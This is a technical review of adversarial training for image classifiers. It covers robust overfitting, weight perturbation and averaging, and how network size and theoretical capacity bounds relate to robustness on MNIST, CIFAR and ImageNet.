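*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* measures how the adversarial loss changes as a network's weights are moved in a random direction. Earlier attempts had found no clear pattern because they reused attack examples made for the original weights, which underestimates the loss. Making new attacks at every point showed that the loss around the weights gets sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widens. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 was most robust at epoch 103. Until then, the loss was flat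 and the gap was small, but both the sharpness and the gap then increased. By epoch 200, the network's robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images.

Flatness alone is not enough. The early-stopped network had the flattest loss of those compared but not the highest robust test accuracy, because it had reached only about 60% on the training images. The aim is to keep training while preventing the loss from becoming sharp. Adversarial weight perturbation does this by attacking the weights as well as the images:

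1. Attack the images in a batch with PGD, as usual.
2. Change the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch. The change to each layer may be no larger than a small fraction of the layer's own size, such as 0.5% or 1%.
3. Compute the weight gradient at these altered weights.
4. Undo the change, then use that gradient to update the original weights.

The extra steps add about 8% to training time. These are the results for ResNet-18 after 200 epochs, measured with 20-step PGD at 8/255:

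| Dataset | PGD training: best | PGD training: last | With weight perturbation: best | With weight perturbation: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.36% | 44.49% | 59.12% | 55.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79% | 44.44% | 55.39% | 54.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22% | 20.82% | 30.71% | 30.28% |

On CIFAR-10, the drop from the best version to the last shrank from 8.4 points to 0.7. The best version also improved, which did not happen with weight penalties, cutout or mixup in the same comparison. The gain under AutoAttack was smaller, from 52.60% to 54.04% on the larger network. Small random changes to the weights had no effect, and random changes large enough to flatten the loss made the network hard to train.

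This is the strongest evidence that sharpness matters, because it comes from an intervention rather than a correlation. It doesn't show that sharpness is the root cause, since a network that must tolerate changes to its weights may also be less able to memorise individual images. The two explanations are probably linked. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that most remedies for robust overfitting lead to flatter minima, and its own method, which softens the labels, does too.

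### Weight averaging

Weight averaging is simpler. The trainer keeps a second copy of the network and, after each update, moves the copy's weights a small part of the way towards the network's current weights. The copy doesn't affect training, but it becomes the finished model. Its weights are an average over many recent updates, so peculiarities that come and go between updates tend to cancel out.

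In Pan and Yao's benchmark, weight averaging raised the robust accuracy of PGD training by about six points on top of early stopping, with almost no extra computation. In November 2026, PGD training with weight averaging still had the highest robust accuracy in Pan's comparison of methods on CIFAR-10. Averaging also works well with softer labels. Wei and colleagues cite a 2021 method that used both and raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%.

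### How large the gap is in recent work

Robust overfitting is still a problem. Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with plain PGD for their 2025 paper, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell 5.3 points between its best and last versions. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial solutions.

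Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, measured a different gap, between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. They compared eight methods on a wide 28-layer ResNet. The gaps ranged from 2.86 to 10.36 points on CIFAR-10, from 3.12 to 15.67 on CIFAR-100 and from 8.72 to 19.72 on ImageNet. Their method, which reduces the network's reliance on misleading backgrounds, had the smallest gap on all three. Adversarial weight perturbation had gaps of 6.90, 7.87 and 12.82 points on the same three datasets.

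These gaps are far smaller than the 41-point gap of plain PGD training after 200 epochs, but the comparison is not entirely fair. On the CIFAR datasets, Luo and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and first cut the learning rate at epoch 80, so their networks had only 20 epochs to overfit at a low rate, compared with 100 for the networks of Rice and colleagues.

### Reconciling this with the result from 2014

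In the 2014 MNIST experiment, adversarial validation error was still falling after clean validation error had flattened. This can be consistent with robust overfitting, because the two observations may come from different stages of training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial test error also fell for about the first 100 epochs and rose only later. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial validation error to decide when to stop training, as Rice and colleagues recommend. The finished MNIST networks therefore would not have shown a decline in robustness, even if longer training would have caused one.

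The experiments also differed in several other ways:

| | Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Rice and colleagues, 2020 (main experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| Training attack | FGSM, limit 0.25 | ten-step PGD, limit 8/255 |
| Loss | half clean, half attacked, with dropout | attacked images only |
| Learning rate | schedule not described | 0.1, cut tenfold at epochs 100 and 150 |
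| End of training | chosen by adversarial validation error | fixed at 200 epochs |

Rice and colleagues tested some of these differences. Using validation data to decide when to stop training removed almost all of the decline. Robust overfitting still occurred with FGSM examples and with smoother learning-rate schedules. Including a loss on clean images is not enough to prevent it either, because TRADES does this and still overfitted. They did not test the equal mix from 2014.

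The effect of the dataset is less certain. Like MNIST, SVHN consists of digits, and networks overfitted on it even earlier than on CIFAR-10, so simple classes do not prevent overfitting. But SVHN's colour photographs are much more varied than MNIST's nearly black-and-white images, and Rice and colleagues did not test MNIST. They also did not test dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting and so could have delayed or weakened any decline in the 2014 networks.

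## Experiments on network size and robustness

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the size of their MNIST network and the stopping rule together, but Mądry and colleagues varied size deliberately in 2017. They expected size to matter because a robust classifier may need a more complicated boundary between classes. For example, a straight line may easily separate dots of two classes on a sheet of paper. But under an ℓ∞ limit, a robust classifier has to give the right answer throughout a square around each dot. The line may cut through some of the squares, so a boundary that avoids them all may have to bend.

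Suppose class A has dots at (0, 0) and (6, 0), and class B has one dot at (3, 1.5). A horizontal line at height 0.75 separates the classes and withstands any attack with ε below 0.75. No other straight line does better. At ε = 1, the squares around A's dots reach up to a height of 1, and the square around B's dot reaches down to 0.5. Any straight line that keeps both A squares on one side also keeps everything between them on that side, including the bottom of B's square. Two vertical lines, at 1.5 and 4.5, withstand any attack with ε below 1.5 if the classifier labels points between them B and all other points A.

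The picture doesn't show how much larger a network has to be for real images. Some proofs address that, but most of the evidence comes from training networks of different sizes and attacking them.

### Doubling an MNIST network

The smallest MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a hidden layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers and trained each network at a perturbation limit of 0.3. As the networks grew, the loss on PGD examples fell.

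Small networks trained with PGD assigned every digit to the same class, although networks of the same size classified digits accurately after ordinary training.

The two-pixel classifier from earlier sections shows why training might lead to such a useless result. With weights (1, 2) and a limit of 1, the attack lowers the score from 1.2 to −1.8, and the loss is 1.95. With both weights at zero, the score is zero and the loss is 0.69, whatever the attacker does. Any other weights give a higher loss, because at this limit the attacker can always push the score below zero. Training therefore shrinks the weights until the image no longer affects the score. Similarly, a digit classifier can give each of the ten classes a probability of 10% for every image, which fixes its loss at about 2.3.

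The training method may have contributed to the collapse, so the collapse does not prove that a small network is unable to represent a robust classifier. Dong and colleagues found that PGD training could fail on random labels when TRADES succeeded with the same network. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, trained an MNIST network with 4 and 8 filters, twice as many as in the smallest network of Mądry and colleagues, and reached a robust test accuracy of 87.1% at the same limit.

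A robust network may also not use much of its capacity. The large MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had 32 filters in its first layer but used only three of them after PGD training. Each of the three had a single nonzero weight, so it did little more than apply a threshold to the brightness of each pixel. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the filter's output for a pixel of brightness 0.1 stays at zero if an attacker can add at most 0.3. This hints that extra filters may help training find a robust solution, even if that solution doesn't need them all. But when the researchers tried to build the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

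### Widening a CIFAR-10 network

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard ResNet with a version whose layers were ten times wider. These are their test accuracies at a perturbation limit of 8/255:

| Training | Network | Unaltered images | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
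| FGSM examples | wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD examples | wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Extra width did not help training on FGSM examples, since both networks failed completely under PGD. With PGD training, the wide network was 7.9 points more accurate than the standard one on unaltered images but only 2.1 points more accurate under 20-step PGD. Under that attack, it still correctly classified 52% of the images it had classified correctly when unaltered, compared with 55% for the standard network. The extra width therefore mostly reduced the loss of accuracy on unaltered images caused by adversarial training, which was 13.3 points for the standard network and 7.9 for the wide one.

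The same caution applies to attacks made on one network and used against another. Mądry and colleagues concluded that larger networks resist these attacks better. Against seven-step PGD examples made on a separately trained copy, the standard PGD-trained network was 57.7% accurate and the wide one 64.2%. But each figure is about 73% of that network's accuracy without an attack, so nearly all of the difference comes from the wide network's higher accuracy on clean images.

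### Width and depth on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues had already studied network size on ImageNet in 2016. They multiplied the number of filters in every layer of Inception v3, a convolutional network, by factors between 0.5 and 2. At each size they trained one network with adversarial training and one without, then divided accuracy on attacked images by accuracy on unaltered ones. With adversarial training, this ratio rose steadily with size and approached 1 for one-step attacks at twice the normal width. Without it, the ratio was highest for a medium-sized network.

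They also made the network deeper by adding two blocks of layers, and concluded that the deeper network benefited more from adversarial training. Their figures only partly support this. Under a one-step attack at 8/255, adversarial training raised the original network's accuracy by 47.3 points, from 27.2% to 74.5%, and the deeper network's by 45.6 points, from 30.0% to 75.6%. However, the deeper network lost slightly less clean accuracy (0.6 points instead of 0.8).

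These experiments are weak evidence about robustness because the networks were trained on one-step examples and had almost no robustness to a strong iterative attack. Under iterative attacks, the ratio still tended to rise with network size, with some exceptions, but it never came close to 1. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples. They did not succeed, and suggested that success might require much larger models.

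Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, did get iterative training to work on ImageNet. They trained ResNets of increasing depth on 30-step PGD examples, using 128 graphics processors for their standard set-up, and tested them with 2,000 steps:

| Network (the number is its depth) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
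| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

(The text of the paper gives 68.7% as the deepest network's clean accuracy, which disagrees with its table.)

The perturbation limit was 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet, but the attack was targeted. It had to make the network classify each image as one randomly chosen class, which is harder than causing an arbitrary mistake. The figures are therefore not comparable with those on RobustBench.

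Xie and Yuille found that going from 152 to 338 layers raised an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by 2.4 points, while the same change raised an ordinarily trained network's clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers. They concluded that networks usually considered deep are still shallow for adversarial training.

As on CIFAR-10, much of the benefit came from recognising more clean images. Between the shallowest and deepest networks, clean accuracy rose by 5.1 points and robust accuracy by 4.5. Of the images classified correctly before the attack, the share still classified correctly under attack rose only from 68% to 69%. The gains still suggest that adversarial training needs more capacity, because ordinary training gained so little from the extra layers. Xie and Yuille suspected that the shallower networks were underfitting, but they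 did not report accuracy on attacked training images, which would have been the most direct test.

### Fitting the training images and handling new ones

Ding and colleagues measured accuracy on attacked training images. They trained 28-layer wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, changing only the width. A width factor of 4 means four times as many filters per layer as a factor of 1.

| Width factor | Clean test accuracy, ordinary training | Robust training accuracy, PGD training | Robust test accuracy, PGD training |
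|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.4% | 32.4% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 92.5% | 50.4% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 90.3% | 43.2% |

The narrowest network was clearly underfitting. It did badly even on the attacked images it had trained on, although a network of the same size reached 84.4% accuracy on new images with ordinary training. Among the wider networks, increasing the width from 1 to 4 raised robust accuracy by 39.9 points on training images but lowered it by 2.3 points on test images.

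On MNIST, robust training accuracy rose from 86.9% to 99.8% as the network became 32 times wider. Robust test accuracy reached 95.2% at half the standard width and then stayed at about 95%. Once a network can fit the attacked training images, extra capacity doesn't necessarily improve accuracy on new ones.

But the CIFAR-10 result also depends on when training ended. Ding and colleagues trained for a fixed 80,000 updates, or about 205 epochs, and cut the learning rate at about epochs 102 and 154. Rice and colleagues observed robust overfitting on almost the same schedule, so the wide network was probably most robust long before training ended.

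Rice and colleagues varied the width of the same 28-layer design and recorded both the best and the final version of each network. As width increased, adversarial test error at the end of training fell, rose and then fell again. This pattern, called double descent, also appears in ordinary training. There, the second fall usually begins around the size needed to fit all the training data. In these adversarially trained networks, it began at a width factor of about 5, well before the networks could fit all the attacked training images.

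This helps reconcile the two studies. Ding and colleagues' widest CIFAR-10 network had a width factor of 4, so they stopped just before extra width started to help again.

The best versions improved with width too. Rice and colleagues gave these figures for their two largest networks:

| Width factor | Adversarial test error, best version | Adversarial test error, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
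| 20 | 41.8% | 48.8% |

Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, because each layer then has twice as many inputs and twice as many outputs. The 1.4-point gain in the best version is modest for that many more weights. Robust overfitting also remained, though it fell from 8.2 points to 7.0. Longer training and larger networks can both be seen as ways to let a model fit more complicated functions, but they had opposite effects on CIFAR-10. A developer can benefit from a larger network and still stop training early.

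### The data affect how much capacity helps

Ding and colleagues also altered the datasets. They made one version of MNIST with every pixel rounded to black or white, and others with increasingly blurred strokes, then trained and tested separate networks on each. With ordinary training, all the versions were about equally easy, and a half-width network classified around 99% of test digits correctly.

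With adversarial training, by contrast, the half-width network reached 100% robust training accuracy on the rounded digits, 97.9% on the original ones and 80.3% on the most blurred. Even a network four times the standard width reached only 88.7% on the most blurred digits.

Rounded digits are easy to defend because a change of 0.3 cannot move a pixel from 0 or 1 across a threshold of 0.5. A network can undo the attack with a simple filter, similar to those Mądry and colleagues found. Blurred strokes contain many intermediate values, so no single threshold works as well for them. The capacity needed for robustness therefore depends on both the pixel values and how hard the classes are to tell apart.

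The CIFAR-10 results also changed when Ding and colleagues pushed pixel values towards the extremes. On one strongly altered version of the dataset, increasing the width factor from 1 to 4 raised robust test accuracy from 74.9% to 78.1%, whereas the same increase had lowered it on the original images.

### Published ImageNet models compared by size

More recent models cover a wider range of designs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tabulated the size and robustness of 17 models from RobustBench and four others in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). They used AutoAttack at a limit of 4/255 on the same 1,000 ImageNet validation images. Five groups contain the same kind of network at more than one size. In the table below, XCiT, ViT and Swin are transformers, a type of network first developed for text, and ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network.

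| Group | Parameters, smallest to largest | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT | 26 to 104 million | 74.5% to 75.8% | 43.1% to 49.6% | 3.3 points |
| ConvNeXt with added convolutional layers at the input | 29 to 198 million | 73.4% to 78.1% | 50.1% to 60.5% | 3.7 points |
| ViT with added convolutional layers at the input | 23 to 87 million | 73.4% to 76.8% | 49.5% to 56.0% | 3.4 points |
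| Swin, trained with a method called MIMIR | 88 to 197 million | 77.6% to 79.0% | 57.7% to 61.4% | 3.2 points |
| Swin, another training method | 88 to 197 million | 79.1% to 79.6% | 53.1% to 55.5% | 2.1 points |

Larger models were more robust in all five groups, typically by two to four points for each doubling of the parameter count. Robust accuracy also rose more than clean accuracy in every group, unlike in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues and of Xie and Yuille. This means that the larger models in these groups resisted attacks better on images they classified correctly. It's hard to say why the older networks differed, because the perturbation limits, attacks and training methods all changed.

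Size predicts robustness much less well across model families than within them. The ConvNeXt with 29 million parameters had a robust accuracy of 50.1%, and the XCiT with 104 million, almost four times as many, had 49.6%. With only 1,000 test images, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the two models are effectively tied.

How a network is trained can matter even more than its architecture. Three of the 17 models are Swin networks with 88 million parameters each, but their robust accuracies were 38.8%, 53.1% and 57.7%. The 18.9-point spread is far too large to be sampling noise and nearly twice what ConvNeXt gained from a sevenfold increase in size.

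Reznik and colleagues note that the 17 models differ in pre-training (what a network learns before the main training), in adversarial training method, and in how their developers filtered and augmented the data. They also had only one trained copy of each model, so they could not separate the effect of a model's design from random variation between training runs. Even comparisons within a family therefore do not isolate the effect of size.

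The four additional models are somewhat easier to compare, because three of them were trained for 300 epochs with the same optimiser and similar augmentation. Of these three, a ConvNeXt and a Swin, each with almost 200 million parameters, reached 60.1% and 62.3%, a difference within the margin of error, while a ViT with 87 million reached 49.7%. The ViT is both smaller and of a different design, so its lower score cannot be attributed to size alone. The fourth model, a ResNet-101 with 45 million parameters, reached 42.2%, but its training was shorter and used a different optimiser.

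The choice of models could also distort the relationship. Reznik and colleagues started with the 24 highest-ranked entries for this threat model and removed seven related to the models in their main experiment. A small network needs an unusually good training method to rank that high, but a large one may do so with a mediocre method, which would make size look less important than it is. Developers may also put more effort and computation into training their largest models, which would have the opposite effect.

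Xie and Yuille changed the training details while keeping the network fixed, which gives a better idea of how much those details can matter. A ResNet-152 trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images had a robust accuracy of 20.9%. Removing the clean images raised it to 39.2%.

Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalisation, which adjusts the network's internal signals using their average and spread across a batch. Clean and attacked images produce signals with different averages and spreads, so mixing them gives values that suit neither. When they replaced it with a method that normalises each image separately, the network reached 39.0% even with the clean images included.

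Making normalisation work the same way in the last ten epochs of training as it does in testing added another three points. Altogether, the changes to training raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-152 by 21.3 points, while making the network four times deeper added 4.5 points.

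## Theoretical results on the capacity robust classification needs

The experiments on network size suggest that robust classification needs a larger network, but their results always depend on the training method too. Proofs can isolate the effect of size, because they can establish whether any weights would make a network of a given size robust, even if no known training method would find them.

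### Universal approximation

The universal approximation theorem, on which Goodfellow and colleagues relied, shows that some network can copy a given continuous function, but not how large it must be or whether training will find it. To apply the theorem here, we first need a continuous function that is robust. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, give one for two classes, A and B:

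f(x) = (distance to B − distance to A) / (distance to A + distance to B)

The function f is positive when x is closer to class A and negative when x is closer to class B. If the two classes are at least 2ε apart, an attacker who moves an image by less than ε leaves it closer to its own class, so f still classifies it correctly. f also changes gradually, so a network can approximate it closely enough to be robust too.

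A general construction of such a network has to divide the input space into cells small enough that f hardly changes within each, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension d. Li and colleagues proved that roughly (1/(ε − r))^d parameters are enough, where r is the perturbation limit. The closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, so ε is at most half that, or 0.106. With ε = 0.106, r = 8/255 and d = 3,072, the formula gives 13.4^3,072, which has more than 3,400 digits. That many parameters would be enough for any two classes this far apart, and classifying real photographs may take far fewer.

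### Tasks where simple classifiers are accurate but not robust

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed two tasks to show that robustness can require a more complex classifier. In the first, each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and each entry independently matches the label 51% of the time. The attacker may change every entry by up to 0.5.

Suppose an input consists of 40,000 numbers, each +1 or −1. Their sum averages 800 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 200, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right more than 99.99% of the time. Random noise of up to 0.5 per number typically shifts the sum by only 58, but an attacker with the same limit can shift it by 20,000 and make the classifier wrong on practically every input. Rounding each number to +1 or −1 before summing completely undoes the attack and keeps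 accuracy above 99.99%.

Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier can match this, because each has an adversarial error above some fixed level, however long the list is. Linear classifiers also face a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. One that reads a single number is right 51% of the time, with or without an attack. Adding up three numbers raises clean accuracy to 51.5%, but the attacker can take 1.5 off the sum, so the classifier is right under attack only when all three numbers match the label, which happens 13% of the time.

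Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In Nakkiran's task, some classifier is both, and the trade-off appears only because linear classifiers are too simple to achieve this.

Rounding is hardly more complicated than adding, so Nakkiran's second task has a much larger difference in complexity. It uses a list z of n random bits and a function g that assigns each list a label of 0 or 1 and is extremely hard to compute. The input consists of z and one extra number, which is ε if the label is 1 and 0 if the label is 0. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the extra number without error. An attacker with a limit of ε can erase that number, and the classifier must then compute g from the bits. If g is a random function, this takes time exponential in n, and any faster classifier does barely better than guessing under attack.

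This is a worst-case construction, and Nakkiran considered such a function unlikely to occur in nature. A milder version only needs g to be too hard for networks of a certain size. The easy but fragile feature, which lets a classifier avoid solving the real problem, probably does carry over to images. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) likewise argues that ordinary training favours simple, easy-to-fit features and neglects complex, robust ones.

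### The law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved a bound that applies to almost any kind of network. The paper measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope of the network's output anywhere, so moving an input by an ℓ2 distance r changes the output by at most L × r. If the network outputs +1 for one class and −1 for the other, an attacker has to move an image by at least 1/L to bring its score to zero.

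For a network with p parameters that fits n training points in d dimensions, the law is roughly

L ≥ √(nd/p).

A smooth fit, with L around 1, therefore needs about nd parameters, although about n are enough to fit the points at all. The law has three main assumptions:

- The output varies smoothly with the parameters, and no parameter is enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant over most of them. This holds for high-dimensional Gaussians and for points spread evenly over a sphere. The law also covers mixtures of such distributions, although a mixture need not satisfy isoperimetry itself.
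- The labels are partly random, and the network fits them more closely than anyone could by knowing only the true pattern.

The proof is short if the labels are simply random signs and the inputs come from a single distribution that satisfies isoperimetry:

1. Choose one function before seeing the data. By isoperimetry it is almost constant, so it cannot output +1 on a large share of inputs and −1 on another large share. At least one of the two outputs has a probability below about exp(−d/L²).
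2. About half of the n training points need that rare output, so the probability that the function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions.
4. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², which is the law.

A smooth fit doesn't require many more parameters than this. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that places a smooth bump of the right sign on each training point, and specifying it takes only n(d + 1) numbers.

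MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. But most arrangements of pixels look nothing like digits, and the images may vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke considered effective dimensions between 15 and 150. Without constants and logarithms, the law gives these minimum values of L:

| Parameters | Minimum L if d = 784 | Minimum L if d = 15 |
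|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28.0 | 3.9 |
| 200,000 | 15.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 million | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 47 million | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with results from the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, whose robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law predicts that robustness needs between 1 and 10 million parameters, which is closer than the old rule of one parameter per training point. They rightly call the comparison highly speculative, since the jump came at less than a quarter of the smallest prediction. Ding and colleagues later reached 87.1% with half as many filters as the network at the jump, so robust accuracy also depends on how a network is trained.

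By the same reasoning, a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not yet exist only because networks were too small. This idea remains largely untested, since the largest models in the comparison by Reznik and colleagues still have only about 200 million parameters.

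### What the Lipschitz constant leaves out

Developers care about adversarial error on new images, but the law concerns training error and the function's steepest slope, L. A single steep spot far from any image makes L large without helping an attacker. The law would not hold for the average slope, because a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. The law is stated for ℓ2 changes, although Bubeck and Sellke expect a version to hold for ℓ∞.

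The law assumes noisy labels, but nearly all MNIST labels are correct. Without noise, a small smooth network might fit the data perfectly, and the law would not hold. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the couple of per cent of images that good ordinary models get wrong as the noise. They also point out that the law does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise, and they cite Rice and colleagues' early-stopping experiments as support.

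The strength of the bound also depends heavily on the isoperimetry assumption. Without it, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved the weaker bound L ≥ √(n/p), which does not depend on the dimension. For MNIST and a network with 60,000 parameters, this lowers the bound from 28 to 1. Their other bound, n^(1/d), holds for networks of any size but is only 1.01 for MNIST, where d = 784.

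The Lipschitz constant is also a flawed measure of a classifier's robustness, because multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies L by ten but changes none of the answers. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore used the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They proved that, under isoperimetry and label noise, a classifier that fits the noisy labels has an average distance of at most about √(p/(nd)), so a large average distance again needs around nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances and higher test accuracy. Average distance is a better measure for image classifiers, but it can be large even when many images lie close to the boundary.

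Bubeck and Sellke called the link between their law and adversarial error on new data a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) begins to address it. Suppose noise keeps the squared test error at or above 0.04, but a network has a squared training error of 0.01. If an attack can change the network's output by at most 0.05, its squared training error under attack is at most (0.1 + 0.05)² = 0.0225, while its squared test error under attack is still at least 0.04. A smooth network that fits noise therefore has a gap between training and test error under attack. But the argument uses only the lower bound on clean test error, so it does not explain why the gap on real images is so much wider under attack than on clean inputs.

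### Being robust on the training images

Other proofs do not assume label noise. They concern how many parameters a network needs for robust memorisation, which means classifying N training points correctly under every permitted change. Li and colleagues proved that about N × d nonzero weights are enough when the perturbation limit is less than a quarter of the distance between the classes.

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, worked out how the number of parameters a network needs depends on the size of the attack. They divide the perturbation limit by half the distance between the closest points with different labels. The ratio is 0 when there is no attack, and at 1 the regions that the network must protect touch each other. For N training points with d input dimensions, ordinary memorisation takes about √N + d parameters. Robust memorisation needs no more than that if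 the ratio is below 1/(5N√d), but the number grows as the ratio rises further.

For CIFAR-10, that threshold is about 0.00000007. The actual ratio at 8/255 is about 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm. Kim and colleagues' main bounds are for ℓ2, so plugging in 0.3 gives only a rough illustration. Without constants and logarithms, it yields these figures for 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions:

| Task | Parameters that the hardest dataset requires | Parameters that are always enough |
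|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memorisation | about 3,300 | about 3,300 |
| Robust memorisation at a ratio of 0.3 | about 850,000 | about 3.8 billion |

Li and colleagues' result gives about 154 million nonzero weights for the same task. Kim and colleagues count every entry, including zeros, which helps to explain the difference. Robust memorisation clearly needs more parameters than ordinary memorisation in the worst case, but the estimates vary too widely to help much in choosing a network. CIFAR-10 may also be much easier than the hardest dataset of its size.

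*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) proved that a robust network cannot be arbitrarily narrow, whatever its depth. A narrow first layer maps the inputs into fewer dimensions, and if the regions around two points with different labels then overlap, no later layer can separate them. For ordinary memorisation, by contrast, *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) showed that width and depth can largely substitute for each other, as long as their product is around √N.

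For a width k below the input dimension, the largest perturbation limit that a network can withstand on every dataset of N points shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/k). With 50,000 points, this factor is 0.004 at width 4 and 0.34 at width 20. Width therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of N to keep this factor from shrinking. The constants in the two bounds are very far apart, so these figures show how the required width grows but can't be used to choose the width of a real network.

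### Being robust on new images

Fitting the training points robustly may take a large network, but being robust on new points can take an impossibly large one. Li and colleagues proved this even for classes that a flat plane separates perfectly:

1. Lay out a grid of positions in all dimensions but one.
2. Put one point at each position, either slightly above or slightly below a height of ½ in the remaining dimension. The points above form one class and the points below form the other.
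3. Let an attacker move points up or down by more than this small offset. Height then no longer reveals the class, so a robust classifier has to know the right answer for every grid position.
4. The answers can follow any pattern at all. A network with few parameters can produce only a limited number of patterns, so for some patterns it must fail on a fixed share of the points.

With five positions per dimension, there are about 2 million grid positions in 10 dimensions and about 10^547 in 784. The required number of parameters grows more slowly but still reaches about 10^91 in 784 dimensions. The construction is similar to Nakkiran's second task, with height as the easy but fragile feature and a lookup table as the hard problem that a robust classifier must solve instead.

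This too is a worst-case construction. Photographs of cats and trucks do not follow an arbitrary pattern, and people still recognise them after small changes without anything like 10^91 parameters. Real images also seem to have few effective dimensions, perhaps slightly more than 10 for MNIST. Li and colleagues proved that when the data lie on a curved surface with k dimensions, the network size needed is exponential in roughly k instead of d. But the proof assumes that the attacker stays on the surface, and an attacker who changes pixels freely would usually leave it. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, k = 10 and classes 0.737 apart, the matching lower bound is less than one parameter, so it is uninformative.

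Li and Li, whose model of robust overfitting appeared earlier, added a case between the two extremes. Their construction starts with an ordinary classifier that is accurate but easy to fool. In the region an attacker can reach around each training image, it replaces the classifier's answer with the stored label. The combined classifier makes no mistakes on attacked training images and remains accurate on new clean images, but new attacked images fool it as easily as before. Each region needs a small block of units to measure the distance to its training image, so the addition takes about N × d parameters, while a fully robust classifier can need exponentially many.

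A network trained on attack examples may therefore reach low training error by memorising, long before it is large enough to be robust in general. Li and Li tested this by varying network size. On MNIST, a tiny network gave every image the same label until it was more than eight times its original size. At twelve times, it reached 99.3% robust accuracy on training images. On CIFAR-10, widening a 34-layer ResNet tenfold raised robust training accuracy from 64.2% to 99.6%. The gap between robust training and test accuracy stayed large as the networks grew, then gradually narrowed in the largest ones. This is encouraging because the worst-case theorem alone gives no reason to expect it at such ordinary sizes.

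### Feature purification

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) offer a rival account, in which the network is already large enough but ordinary training leaves its weights slightly flawed. In their model, each input combines a few features from a long list. Ordinary gradient descent teaches each hidden unit one useful feature plus a faint mixture of all the others, which they call a dense mixture.

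Suppose a typical input contains 27 of 10,000 possible features, each with a strength of about 0.19. With all constants set to 1, each unwanted feature has a weight of 27/10,000 = 0.0027 in the mixture. In an ordinary input, the 27 features partly cancel, so the mixture changes a unit's signal by only about 0.0027. An attacker can move all 10,000 features in the harmful direction. If the attack is a tenth as long as the input, each feature moves by only 0.001, but the mixture adds these changes up and shifts the signal by 0.027. This happens in all 27 active units, for a total shift of about 0.73. The final score is typically around 1, so a shift of this size can change many answers.

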